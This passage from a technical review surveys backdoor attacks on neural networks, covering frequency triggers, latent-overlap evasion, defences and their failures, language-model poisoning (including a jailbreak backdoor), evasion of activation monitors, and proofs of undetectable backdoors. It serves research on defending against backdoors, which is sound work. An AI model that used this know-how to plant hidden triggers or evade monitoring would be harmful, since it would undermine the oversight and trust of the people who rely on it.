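Here x̂ᵢ is the image's latent representation and wₖ holds the final layer's weights for class k (leaving out the constant terms). As in Neural Cleanse, the target class should stand out because it requires an unusually small change, but this method doesn't assume that the trigger is a small patch.

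For example, suppose there are two classes and two latent dimensions, and the hardest clean stop sign falls short of the speed-limit region by 6. If wₖ − wⱼ is (1, 0), the smallest shift is (6, 0), with length 6. If a backdoor changes the difference to (1, 2), the smallest shift is (1.2, 2.4), with length about 2.7. Most of this shift is along the second dimension, where the trigger acts.

The defender picks out the class with the abnormally small shift and fine-tunes the model to classify clean images correctly after the shift is applied. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 99.71% to 2.43%, close to FT-SAM's 2.02%. On road signs, it fell to 2.39%, compared with 34.09% for FT-SAM and 35.53% for FST, both of which left the ASR of BadNets at 100%. SAU did better, at 0.09%.

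None of the six attacks chooses its trigger by frequency or was built for latent overlap. A frequency trigger shouldn't matter much, because the method does not analyse the pixels. Complete overlap could matter a great deal. If triggered stop signs land among genuine speed-limit signs in latent space, the final layer needs no extra route to that class, and the smallest shift may be of ordinary size. The method might still help, since the average ASR was only 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and 4.24% on road signs when Iwahana and colleagues skipped the identification step and used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step.

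### Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

An experiment by Iwahana and colleagues suggests that pruning doesn't always remove a backdoor. They used their estimated shift to choose which neurons to prune from a BadNets model of road signs, and the ASR dropped from 100% to 0.30%. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on clean images, and the ASR rose to 98.81%. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so they can't have taught the model to associate it with the target class. Much of that association must have survived the pruning. Fine-tuning doesn't always raise the ASR, though. For LIRA, an attack with a learned, nearly invisible trigger, it lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 87.60% after pruning to 26.02%.

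Two papers from 2024 made the same point more generally. Zhu, Liang and Wu, in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense*, found that backdoors often lie dormant in models after an erasure defence. An attacker could reactivate them by adding a small optimised change to the original trigger, in some cases only by querying the model. Min and colleagues, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that cleaned models quickly relearned the backdoor from very few poisoned images. They traced this to the cleaned weights staying too close to the backdoored ones, and proposed an extra tuning step, Path-Aware Minimization, that moves them further away.

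The newer defences handle this problem differently. The neural polarizer adds a layer but leaves the original backdoor in place, so removing the layer restores the backdoor. But its training covers any small change that pushes an image towards the target class, so it may also resist a modified trigger, as long as the trigger and the modification together stay within the size limit. Iwahana and colleagues instead change the model's weights, training the model to give the correct answer despite the shift.

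The decoy is meant to keep the main network from learning the backdoor at all, which would leave nothing to reactivate. One of the paper's examples casts some doubt on this. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues examined a poisoned BadNets image, the short branch predicted the target class, as intended, but the main network predicted a different wrong class with near-total confidence. The training objective rewards the two branches for disagreeing, so the main network may have learned to respond to the trigger by avoiding the target class. This would be a complete success for the defence as measured by ASR, but the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly would reveal the problem.

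Reactivation and relearning tests also need a clean model for comparison, because small optimised changes can fool any ordinary network, and any network can learn a new trigger from enough poisoned images. A backdoor could reasonably count as removed if reviving it took as much effort as planting one in a clean model. The low ASRs reported here for FTrojan, DUBA and Adap-Blend all come from tests with the attack's usual trigger, so they show that a defence can suppress these backdoors, but not whether it removes them.

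## Do the findings carry over to larger and multimodal models?

The findings carry over only partly. Frequency triggers also work on vision-language models, which take an image and a prompt and reply in text, and in federated learning, where many parties train one model jointly. None of the tests described below includes Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch or WaveAttack, so any claim that latent overlap would hide a backdoor in larger models is mostly extrapolation from small classifiers.

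### What changes outside small classifiers

Spectral Signatures and similar detectors look for a second group within one class. A model that writes captions has no target class, so a defender has to find something else to compare. The same problem arises with CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) therefore compares each image with a random batch of others, since using the whole dataset could take too much computation.

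Poison can also make up a tiny share of a large training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, though 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (words or pieces of words). If poison made up that share of a class, the guarantee for Spectral Signatures would require a gap of about 1,900σ, compared with 24.5σ at 1%.

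The defender may also have access to only part of the system. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) considers a developer who downloads a text encoder without its training data or the classifier that will use it. In federated learning, the server combines updates from many participants but never sees their data.

### A frequency trigger in vision-language models

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) planted a frequency trigger in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. In each model, a smaller projector connects a vision encoder to a language model. The attacker controls training but changes only the projector, using a dataset in which 40% of the examples are poisoned.

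The trigger, like FIBA's, blends a second image's Fourier amplitudes into those of the clean image. This attack does so within a chosen frequency band. When the trigger is present, the model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal reply.

On questions from the VQAv2 dataset, the ASR was 99.6% for BLIP-2, 92.4% for InstructBLIP and 79.6% for LLaVA. The table shows the captioning results for two sets of photographs.

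| Model | Photographs | ASR (%) | After JPEG (%) | After Gaussian blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Flickr8k | 99.6 | 64.0 | 61.5 |
| BLIP-2 | COCO | 89.3 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| InstructBLIP | Flickr8k | 99.8 | 64.0 | 75.9 |
| InstructBLIP | COCO | 83.6 | 59.1 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA | Flickr8k | 98.4 | 53.2 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA | COCO | 54.5 | 51.6 | 9.8 |

FreqDoor survived JPEG compression much better than FTrojan and DUBA did on small classifiers, but the comparison is only rough. Prodhan and colleagues don't give the strength of either filter or the quality of the captions afterwards. Their trigger is also much stronger than FTrojan's. At the default setting, its PSNR is about 27.7 dB, or a typical change of 10 grey levels per pixel, so it is doubtful that the trigger is imperceptible, as described. Weakening the trigger at test time raised the PSNR to 33 dB but cut the ASR to between 20% and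 32%. A model trained on the weaker trigger might have done better.

Prodhan and colleagues also restricted the trigger to one frequency band at a time, without retraining the models. Low frequencies alone gave ASRs of 50% to 56%, while middle or high frequencies gave at most 4%. They conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies, which would help explain why it often survives blurring. However, the low-frequency version changed the pixels about eight times as much as the high-frequency one, since photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the trigger's frequency from the effect of its strength.

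### Were classifier detectors a fair test?

Prodhan and colleagues tried three detectors designed for classifiers. Beatrix, the only one not yet described here, checks for unusual combinations of activations. Each detector's threshold was meant to give a false positive rate of 5%.

| Model | Detector | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Spectral Signatures | 12.2 | 5.0 | 0.583 |
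| BLIP-2 | Beatrix | 57.6 | 5.0 | 0.990 |
| BLIP-2 | STRIP | 60.0 | 5.0 | 0.870 |
| InstructBLIP | Spectral Signatures | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.485 |
| InstructBLIP | Beatrix | 21.6 | 5.0 | 0.810 |
| InstructBLIP | STRIP | 50.6 | 5.6 | 0.842 |
| LLaVA | Spectral Signatures | 7.6 | 5.0 | 0.463 |
| LLaVA | Beatrix | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.578 |
| LLaVA | STRIP | 34.4 | 53.1 | 0.433 |

One of the figures for Beatrix on BLIP-2 must be wrong, because a detector that catches 57.6% of triggered images at an FPR of 5% can have an AUROC of at most 0.979. STRIP's threshold for LLaVA flagged more than half of the clean images, so the calibration failed and the TPR means little.

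Spectral Signatures did no better than guessing on InstructBLIP and LLaVA, but it could have failed even without the strong overlap between clean and poisoned features that Prodhan and colleagues infer. The direction of greatest variation may reflect what the photographs show rather than the trigger, as in WaveAttack's test. The proportion of triggered images, which the paper doesn't give, also matters. If half the images carried the trigger, both groups would lie equally far from the shared average, and the squared score couldn't distinguish them even if they were far apart. Beatrix's AUROC of 0.810 on InstructBLIP suggests that the two groups do differ there.

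STRIP needs more adaptation, because it measures the entropy of class probabilities and these models produce text. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) replaced entropy with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They blended each image with five others and measured how much the perplexity of the replies varied. This separated nearly all poisoned images from clean ones for two existing attacks, AnyDoor and Shadowcast.

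They also adapted ONION, a text defence that looks for out-of-place words. Their version repeatedly deletes words from the reply when doing so makes the sentence much less surprising. It cut TrojVLM's ASR from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that TrojVLM inserts predetermined text while keeping the rest of the reply coherent. FreqDoor does the same, so this filter might well catch it however carefully the attacker hides the trigger in the image. Prodhan and colleagues didn't test the filter, so their results are little guide to how FreqDoor would fare against a defender who had prepared for a model that writes text.

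The word filter failed against Tran and Nguyen's own attack, which makes the model answer a hidden question instead of the user's, for example by naming the second-closest object instead of the closest. The reply sounds natural and depends on the image, and the filter removed nothing from it. The adapted STRIP caught the attack only when the hidden question called for a different kind of answer than the task required.

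A customer who has the model's weights could inspect the model instead. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how a suspect model and the developer's official version spread their attention over clean images. On LLaVA and another model, Otter, the method had an average AUROC of 0.966 against three attacks, none of which was a frequency attack. It might also detect FreqDoor, because FreqDoor alters the projector, whose output the language model attends to, but that is a guess.

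### A faint patch in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh them against one another. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) found that this makes a patch trigger less dependent on its position. In a small convolutional network, the trigger stopped working when they moved it by a few pixels. In a transformer, a trigger placed only in the centre during training also worked in most other patches.

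PASTA adds a faint pattern to one 16×16-pixel patch and varies its position during training. The attacker controls training and alternates between adjusting the model and the trigger, penalising visible changes and changes in the attention map, which shows how much weight each patch receives. The ASR averaged 99.13% across all patch positions and four datasets.

PASTA's two kinds of stealth, visual and attentional, therefore don't concern the frequency spectrum or latent overlap. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the PSNR was 53.8 dB with one trigger, but PASTA's best results against defences come from adding the trigger to ten or twenty patches. Ten equal changes would lower the PSNR by 10 dB, to about 44 dB, so the triggers should still be hard to see. The attention measurements use only one trigger, so they don't show whether ten would keep the attentional stealth.

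The table gives the ASR after each defence on the ImageNet subset, with triggers in fixed positions.

| Defence | One trigger (%) | Ten triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping patches | 38.2 | 92.6 |
| Shuffling patches | 43.0 | 92.2 |
| Shuffling, then dropping | 34.0 | 88.2 |
| Covering the area with most attention (BAVT) | 57.4 | 100 |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 62.3 | 100 |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

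The 5×5 blur lowered benign accuracy by about one point or less, far less than the 3×3 blur did in the LADDER tests on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because these images are 224 pixels wide instead of 32, so the same blur removes much less useful detail. If so, filtering could be more practical on large images than the results for small ones suggest. But on CIFAR-10, ten triggers still had an ASR of 82.2% after the 5×5 blur.

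DBAVT flags images whose predicted label changes unusually often or rarely when patches are dropped or shuffled. It caught 73.4% of CIFAR-10 images with one fixed trigger but only 4.0% with ten. Its false positive rate was about 11% in both cases. PASTA also evaded STRIP and Neural Cleanse.

Liu and colleagues adapted Fine-Pruning and ANP from convolutional layers to a transformer's fully connected layers. Both failed for a different reason, as pruning damaged performance on the normal task before it removed the backdoor. With ANP, disabling 10% of neurons cut benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.6%. This is better evidence that the adapted defence doesn't suit transformers than that PASTA hides well in the weights.

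The same team had designed LADDER but left it out of the comparison, saying that attacks designed for convolutional networks are less effective on transformers. The paper therefore has no results for a low-frequency trigger on this kind of model, and it doesn't test Activation Clustering, SPECTRE or any other detector based on latent separation.

### A frequency trigger in federated learning

In personalised federated learning, the participants, called clients, keep some parts of the model to themselves. Researchers had expected this to weaken backdoors, because the other clients dilute a malicious client's influence as they adapt their own models.

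Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DCInject* with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Their trigger removes part of the zero-frequency component, which represents an image's average brightness, and adds random noise in the frequency domain. An adaptive version shapes the noise to suit human vision and the image's texture. The malicious clients can alter their own data and training but can't see other clients' data or change how the server combines the updates.

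They then applied the fine-tuning defence I-BAU and compared the result with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | ResNet-10: ASR before → after I-BAU (%) | VGG-16: ASR before → after I-BAU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DCInject, frequency version | 97.32 → 88.76 | 75.10 after |
| DCInject, adaptive version | 99.06 → 66.38 | 98.20 → 90.30 |
| BadNets patch | 98.12 → 9.52 | 98.24 → 58.56 |

Both versions of DCInject survived better than the patch on both networks, but neither was consistently stronger. It's unclear how much of the advantage comes from using frequency. In Zhu, Wei and colleagues' road-sign tests, which used ordinary training, I-BAU cut the ASRs of FTrojan and the smooth low-frequency trigger to below 8%. Birhan and colleagues compared DCInject with FTrojan in ordinary training, where both had ASRs above 98%, but didn't apply I-BAU in that test. Testing I-BAU against both triggers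 in ordinary and federated training would show whether the trigger or the federated setting matters more.

The networks are small image classifiers, so these results extend the evidence to a new way of training but not to larger models. The paper also reports neither PSNR nor a test of latent separation.

### Language models

Image frequency has no direct counterpart in text. An attacker can brighten one pixel slightly and darken the next, but can't make a similarly small change to a word. Token numbers in a language model's vocabulary are arbitrary, so adding 2 to one gives an unrelated token, and a Fourier transform of the numbers would mostly reflect the order of the vocabulary. The model turns tokens into vectors that can vary smoothly, but a slightly shifted vector normally matches no token that an attacker could type.

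Research on language-model backdoors does use the word "frequency", but with another meaning. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) applies it to the mapping from inputs to outputs, which has a low frequency if the output changes slowly as the input changes. It finds that backdoors tend towards lower frequencies than the normal task. This fits the idea that a backdoor is a simple shortcut, but it isn't evidence about triggers hidden in an input's frequency spectrum.

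Latent separation does have a counterpart in language models, which also have internal activations. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors leave similar traces in these activations. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy and recorded which features changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors with different triggers and behaviours.

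Some of these features help to cause the behaviour. One backdoor made the model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. Suppressing one of these features reduced that backdoor's ASR by 96%, even though the backdoor hadn't been used to find the feature.

Mahmoud and colleagues built a detector by training a classifier on the ten features that changed most under a "jailbreak" backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests. They then applied it to other backdoors without retraining. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed, so the classifier couldn't rely on the prompts' subject matter.

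The published averages include the jailbreak backdoor and use whichever of two kinds of classifier did better for each model. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's detailed results, use only one kind, a random forest, and include only the five other fine-tuned backdoors.

| Model | Published average AUROC | Average on unseen backdoors | Range on unseen backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
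| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.665–0.867 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.596–0.895 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.586–0.781 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.492–0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.516–0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.496 | 0.211–0.730 |

The shared features are a real signal in some models, but on Llama the random forest was no better than guessing on average. The approach also did badly on a backdoor that the researchers planted by editing the weights directly, with an AUROC of 0.523 on Qwen3-8B. The shared features did not respond strongly to an "inductive" backdoor or give reliable control over it. In this kind of backdoor, the model generalises a narrow association from its training data to unrelated questions.

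None of these attackers tried to hide their backdoors from the detector. Adaptive attackers can also target monitors that read activations. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test an attack trained to make triggered and clean prompts look alike in these features, which would be the closest equivalent to the latent-overlap attacks on image classifiers.

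## Could any detector be guaranteed to work?

No detector can catch every possible backdoor without assuming something about the data or the attack, because a trigger may be identical to something that occurs naturally. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no efficient test can find. But defenders who make assumptions can get some guarantees, including for methods that remove a backdoor without finding it.

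### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when those things had hats on.

Suppose a defender finds a hundred images of cats in hats in a training set. The owners may have dressed up their pets, or an attacker may have added the hats. If the images are the same either way, a detector must treat them the same way, so its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate and it does no better than guessing. To do better, the defender has to make an assumption, such as that clean training sets contain few cats in hats.

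Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to poison anything. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". It's unclear whether a detector should flag either.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, put numbers on the difficulty. Their detector must decide whether a training set came from a clean distribution P₀ or from a mixture of P₀ and a backdoor distribution P_b. Its error α is the average of its false-positive rate and the share of backdoors it misses, so guessing gives ½. Even if the detector has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, keeping the error to α for every allowed pair of distributions requires at least

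N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α))

training samples. Here |X| is the number of possible images, and β limits how much P₀ and P_b may overlap.

With a million possible images, β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is about 40 samples. To see why, suppose clean images are spread evenly over the million, and the attacker draws the whole training set from a secret list of 1,000. Each image looks normal by itself, so the defender notices nothing until images start to repeat, which becomes likely after about 40 draws. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the bound is 10³⁶⁹⁷ samples, but the real training set has only 50,000.

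That number is less alarming than it looks, because the theorem requires a detector to succeed on every clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios, but argue that a detector has to take the attacker into account, explicitly or implicitly. In a small demonstration, they built a detector that measures data along one known direction, then moved the poisoned points so that the measurements kept the same distribution. The detector missed the attack even at a poisoning rate of 50%.

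### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that is tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks. To measure its strength, they look at how models treat images that have the feature but weren't in their training data. If g(k) is the average margin on those images (the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score) when the training set contains k images with the feature, the strength is

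s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If training on 200 triggered images gives an average margin of 1.00 and training on 201 gives 1.02, the trigger's strength at 200 is 0.02. The argument for the assumption is that a model with no poisoned training data should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, while a successfully attacked model usually does. So g must rise steeply at some point as poisoned images are added.

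The detector works as follows:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the suspect data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 per experiment.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from which training images were present. The weights estimate how much each training image helps every other.
3. Search for groups of images that help one another unusually strongly.
4. Remove the images that turn up most often in those groups, and retrain.

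If the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a wide enough margin, and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the poisoned images provably score better than any other group of the same size. Finding that group exactly takes too much computation, so the practical version uses an approximate search, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

It still worked well in eight experiments on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images was between 10.67% and 75.58%. Filtering and retraining raised it to at least 83% in every experiment, but lowered benign accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 points.

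The assumption failed once, in an experiment with 5% poison. The random subsets contained so many triggered images that adding one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Even with the true list of poisoned images, the strength estimates separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on 30% of the data at a time, instead of half, raised the AUROC to 0.993.

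Regularisation samples could also violate the assumption in another way. Suppose each payload sample raises the margin of other payload samples by 0.02, and each regularisation sample lowers it by 0.02. If the two types are equally common, as in Adap-Blend's main test, adding a triggered image doesn't change that margin on average. The effects can also cancel on the regularisation samples, where their directions are reversed. The feature "contains the trigger" then has a strength of about zero, although the backdoor may still work.

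The asymmetric trigger weakens the argument further. A high attack success rate shows that the model responds to the full trigger, but the detector measures the model's response to the fainter trigger in the training data, which may raise g much less.

The detector could still work, because its search isn't restricted to features that a person could name. The payload samples still help one another, so the search could pick them out without the regularisation samples. Whether it would do so depends on how strongly natural groups, such as near-identical photographs, help one another. This is untested, because none of the eight experiments used regularisation samples. Running the detector on Adap-Blend would be very informative, though it would take a lot of compute.

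### Backdoors protected by cryptography

The hat argument concerns a defender who doesn't know what to look for. In a separate result, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding a backdoor in the supply-chain setting can be as hard as breaking a cryptographic system. They define "undetectable" separately for a defender who can only query the model and for one who can read its weights.

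| Defender's access | Models covered | Mathematical assumption | What no efficient algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |

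A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. They can be used to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the query-only proof, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. A defender who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

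The proofs for a defender who sees the weights rely on randomness in training. In both kinds of network, honest training draws the hidden layer's weights at random and fits only the output layer. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Any efficient test that spotted the pattern would also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. This applies to Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and any future detector.

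These results are strong but apply to a narrow class of models. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proofs for visible weights cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Training changes all the weights of a ResNet, and nobody has an exact description of the resulting distribution. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks, but has a formal proof only for an idealised setting. Other constructions cover arbitrary networks using program obfuscation, which is still far too slow to be practical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a stronger kind of backdoor that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

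An attacker who only poisons data seems unable to get this kind of cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a hidden rule that decides which inputs are triggers and reaches the model only through its training labels. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, it has learned the rule from its training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

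Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's model followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the model nor the defender did better than guessing.

The proof offers only limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which are often hard to get. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. Finally, it requires that training and test inputs come from the same distribution and that training labels follow the rule. Adap-Blend seems to violate the first condition with its asymmetric trigger and the second with its regularisation samples.

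### Checking one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input activates a backdoor. In the paper's game, the attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f. A trigger input is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a function f* that must differ from f on the trigger but can differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

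The defender labels random inputs using the suspect function, trains a new model on them, and runs that model on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the new models give a different answer from the suspect function. If ε, the fraction of inputs whose answers the attacker altered, is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any altered answer, so most of the new models are trained only on unaltered answers.

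With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given type can assign every possible combination of labels. With limited computing power, the defender can still win for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn. But if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of moderate size.

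Some defences are also much faster than learning. In a decision tree with uniformly distributed inputs, a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long branch, so the defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that an input reaches.

These guarantees are hard to apply here mainly because they assume a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues need that assumption because an attacker who chose the trigger could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable. The attackers in this report do choose their triggers, and a stop sign with a yellow square isn't a random draw from ordinary road signs. The guarantees also require a smaller ε as VC dimension grows, and a network with millions of weights can have a VC dimension in the millions or higher, so ε would have to be tiny.

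### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could deal with even an undetectable backdoor. It compares the defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on some inputs, possibly including 3 + 4. We can pick a random number, say 58, and ask the program for 3 + 58, which is 61, and 4 − 58, which is 46. Adding those gives 107, or 7 modulo 100, so we get the answer without asking the program for 3 + 4. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

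Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. They query the model at two random points on a line through the suspect input, extend the line to estimate the answer there, and take the median over many such lines. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the random points. They have a similar method for polynomials, and one that produces a whole clean model when the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. (This refers to how labels depend on inputs, and has nothing to do with the frequencies in an image.)

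These methods are appealing because they need no security assumption about the suspect model. The defender can check its average accuracy directly, and the other assumptions concern the task. Image classification doesn't satisfy those task assumptions. Labels such as "stop sign" aren't close to a linear function of the pixels, and photographs aren't uniformly distributed over the possible images. Even for a linear task with 3,072 inputs, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, the basic method guarantees an answer to within 1 only if the model is usually accurate to within about 1/61,000.

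The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, prevents small enough changes to the input from altering the result much. This should work against faint triggers such as FTrojan's, because the noise only has to be much larger than the trigger. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a stronger trigger.

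### What follows for WaveAttack and Adap-Blend

Pichler and colleagues prove that for every detector, there is an attack that defeats it. This doesn't imply that any single attack defeats every detector, let alone that WaveAttack or Adap-Blend does. Once an attack is public, the defender can generate examples of it. If the defender knows both the clean and the backdoored distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible test, whose error depends only on how much the distributions differ. Adap-Blend's trigger is visible, and WaveAttack's probably is too at test time, so a test designed for either attack should have a large difference to detect.

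The cryptographic proofs don't cover these attacks either. Those proofs show that a successful detector would solve a hard mathematical problem, and nobody has shown this for WaveAttack or Adap-Blend. The evidence that these attacks are hard to detect still comes from tests against particular detectors.

For the same reason, a detector's success in experiments doesn't refute the theorems. BARBIE, for example, succeeds against Adap-Blend by comparing models with known benign ones, which amounts to assuming what a clean model looks like. Refuting the 2022 proofs for networks with visible weights would take an efficient detector that finds those particular backdoors. Building one would also solve a problem on which some modern encryption depends.

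## What evaluation would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would test every attack against every kind of defence under the same conditions, and let both attackers and defenders adapt. The published tests fall well short of that. None of the papers discussed so far tests FTrojan, DUBA, LADDER, WaveAttack or 3S-Attack against the newer detectors that catch Adap-Blend, and of these five attacks, only WaveAttack and 3S-Attack have been tested against a latent-clustering detector.

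### Who has tested what

The table sorts defences into seven families. "Older detectors" are STRIP, Neural Cleanse and similar methods, and "newer detectors" are BARBIE, TED-LaST, FLARE, MMBD-CSO and MSPC. "Input cleaning" covers blurring, compression and repainting. "Other erasure" covers fine-tuning and altered training. Each cell shows whether the attack's designers, other researchers or both ran a test. A dash means that none of these papers includes a test, though one may exist elsewhere.

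| Attack | Older detectors | Spectral detectors | Input cleaning | Latent clustering | Newer detectors | Pruning | Other erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Designers | Both | Both | – | – | Others | Both |
| DUBA | Designers | Designers | Others | – | – | Both | Others |
| LADDER | Designers | Designers | Designers | – | – | Designers | Designers |
| Adap-Blend | Others | Others | – | Designers | Others | Others | Others |
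| WaveAttack | Designers | Designers | Both | Designers | – | Both | Others |
| 3S-Attack | Designers | Designers | – | Designers | – | Designers | – |

Eleven of the 42 cells are blank, and another 16 have evidence only from the attack's designers. LADDER and 3S-Attack have no independent tests.

The latent-clustering column has the weakest evidence for attacks claimed to have both kinds of stealth. WaveAttack's entry comes from the Spectral Signatures test that mixed several classes, and Activation Clustering detected 3S-Attack. So no attack in the table has both an inconspicuous trigger and convincing evidence that it evades latent clustering.

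The computing required doesn't explain these gaps. Liu and colleagues found a LADDER trigger for CIFAR-10 in about seven minutes on one graphics card, and they have published their code. Running SPECTRE on the result would mean training one small network per run.

### Why the filled cells are hard to compare

Several papers use the 2021 spectral detector, but their results for the same attacks differ widely. The table shows the share of triggered images that the detector flagged.

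| Attack | DUBA paper (%) | WaveAttack paper (%) | 3S-Attack paper, road signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.72 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | 68.95 | 0.12 | 6.11 |
| FIBA | 58.2 | – | 99.98 |
| The paper's own attack | 49.96 | 5.71 | 1.46 |

Only one of the three papers, by Yin and colleagues, gives a false-positive rate for the test. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* that DUBA bypasses the detector because the detector catches fewer than half of the triggered images. But catching half of them amounts to guessing only if the detector also flags half of the clean images. If it flags 2% of the clean images, catching 49.96% of the triggered ones is useful to the defender.

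The same attack also varies from paper to paper. On CIFAR-10, FIBA's attack success rate (ASR) was 99.3% in the DUBA paper, 97.6% in the LADDER paper, 75.4% in the WaveAttack paper and 65.9% in the 3S-Attack paper. DUBA's PSNR on the same dataset was 38.0 dB in the DUBA paper and 29.4 dB in the LADDER paper, so the typical pixel change was 2.7 times as large in the LADDER paper.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as evasion either. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, which introduced Adap-Blend, counts a defence as failed if the ASR stays above 20%. Xu and Koffas set the threshold at 60%. Gao and colleagues say DUBA survives Fine-Pruning because benign accuracy falls below 50% before the ASR does, but nobody would keep a classifier that had lost so much accuracy.

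Where an experiment appears in a paper can also affect the impression it leaves. The main text on LADDER describes how it evades STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, while an appendix reports six more recent defences on CIFAR-10:

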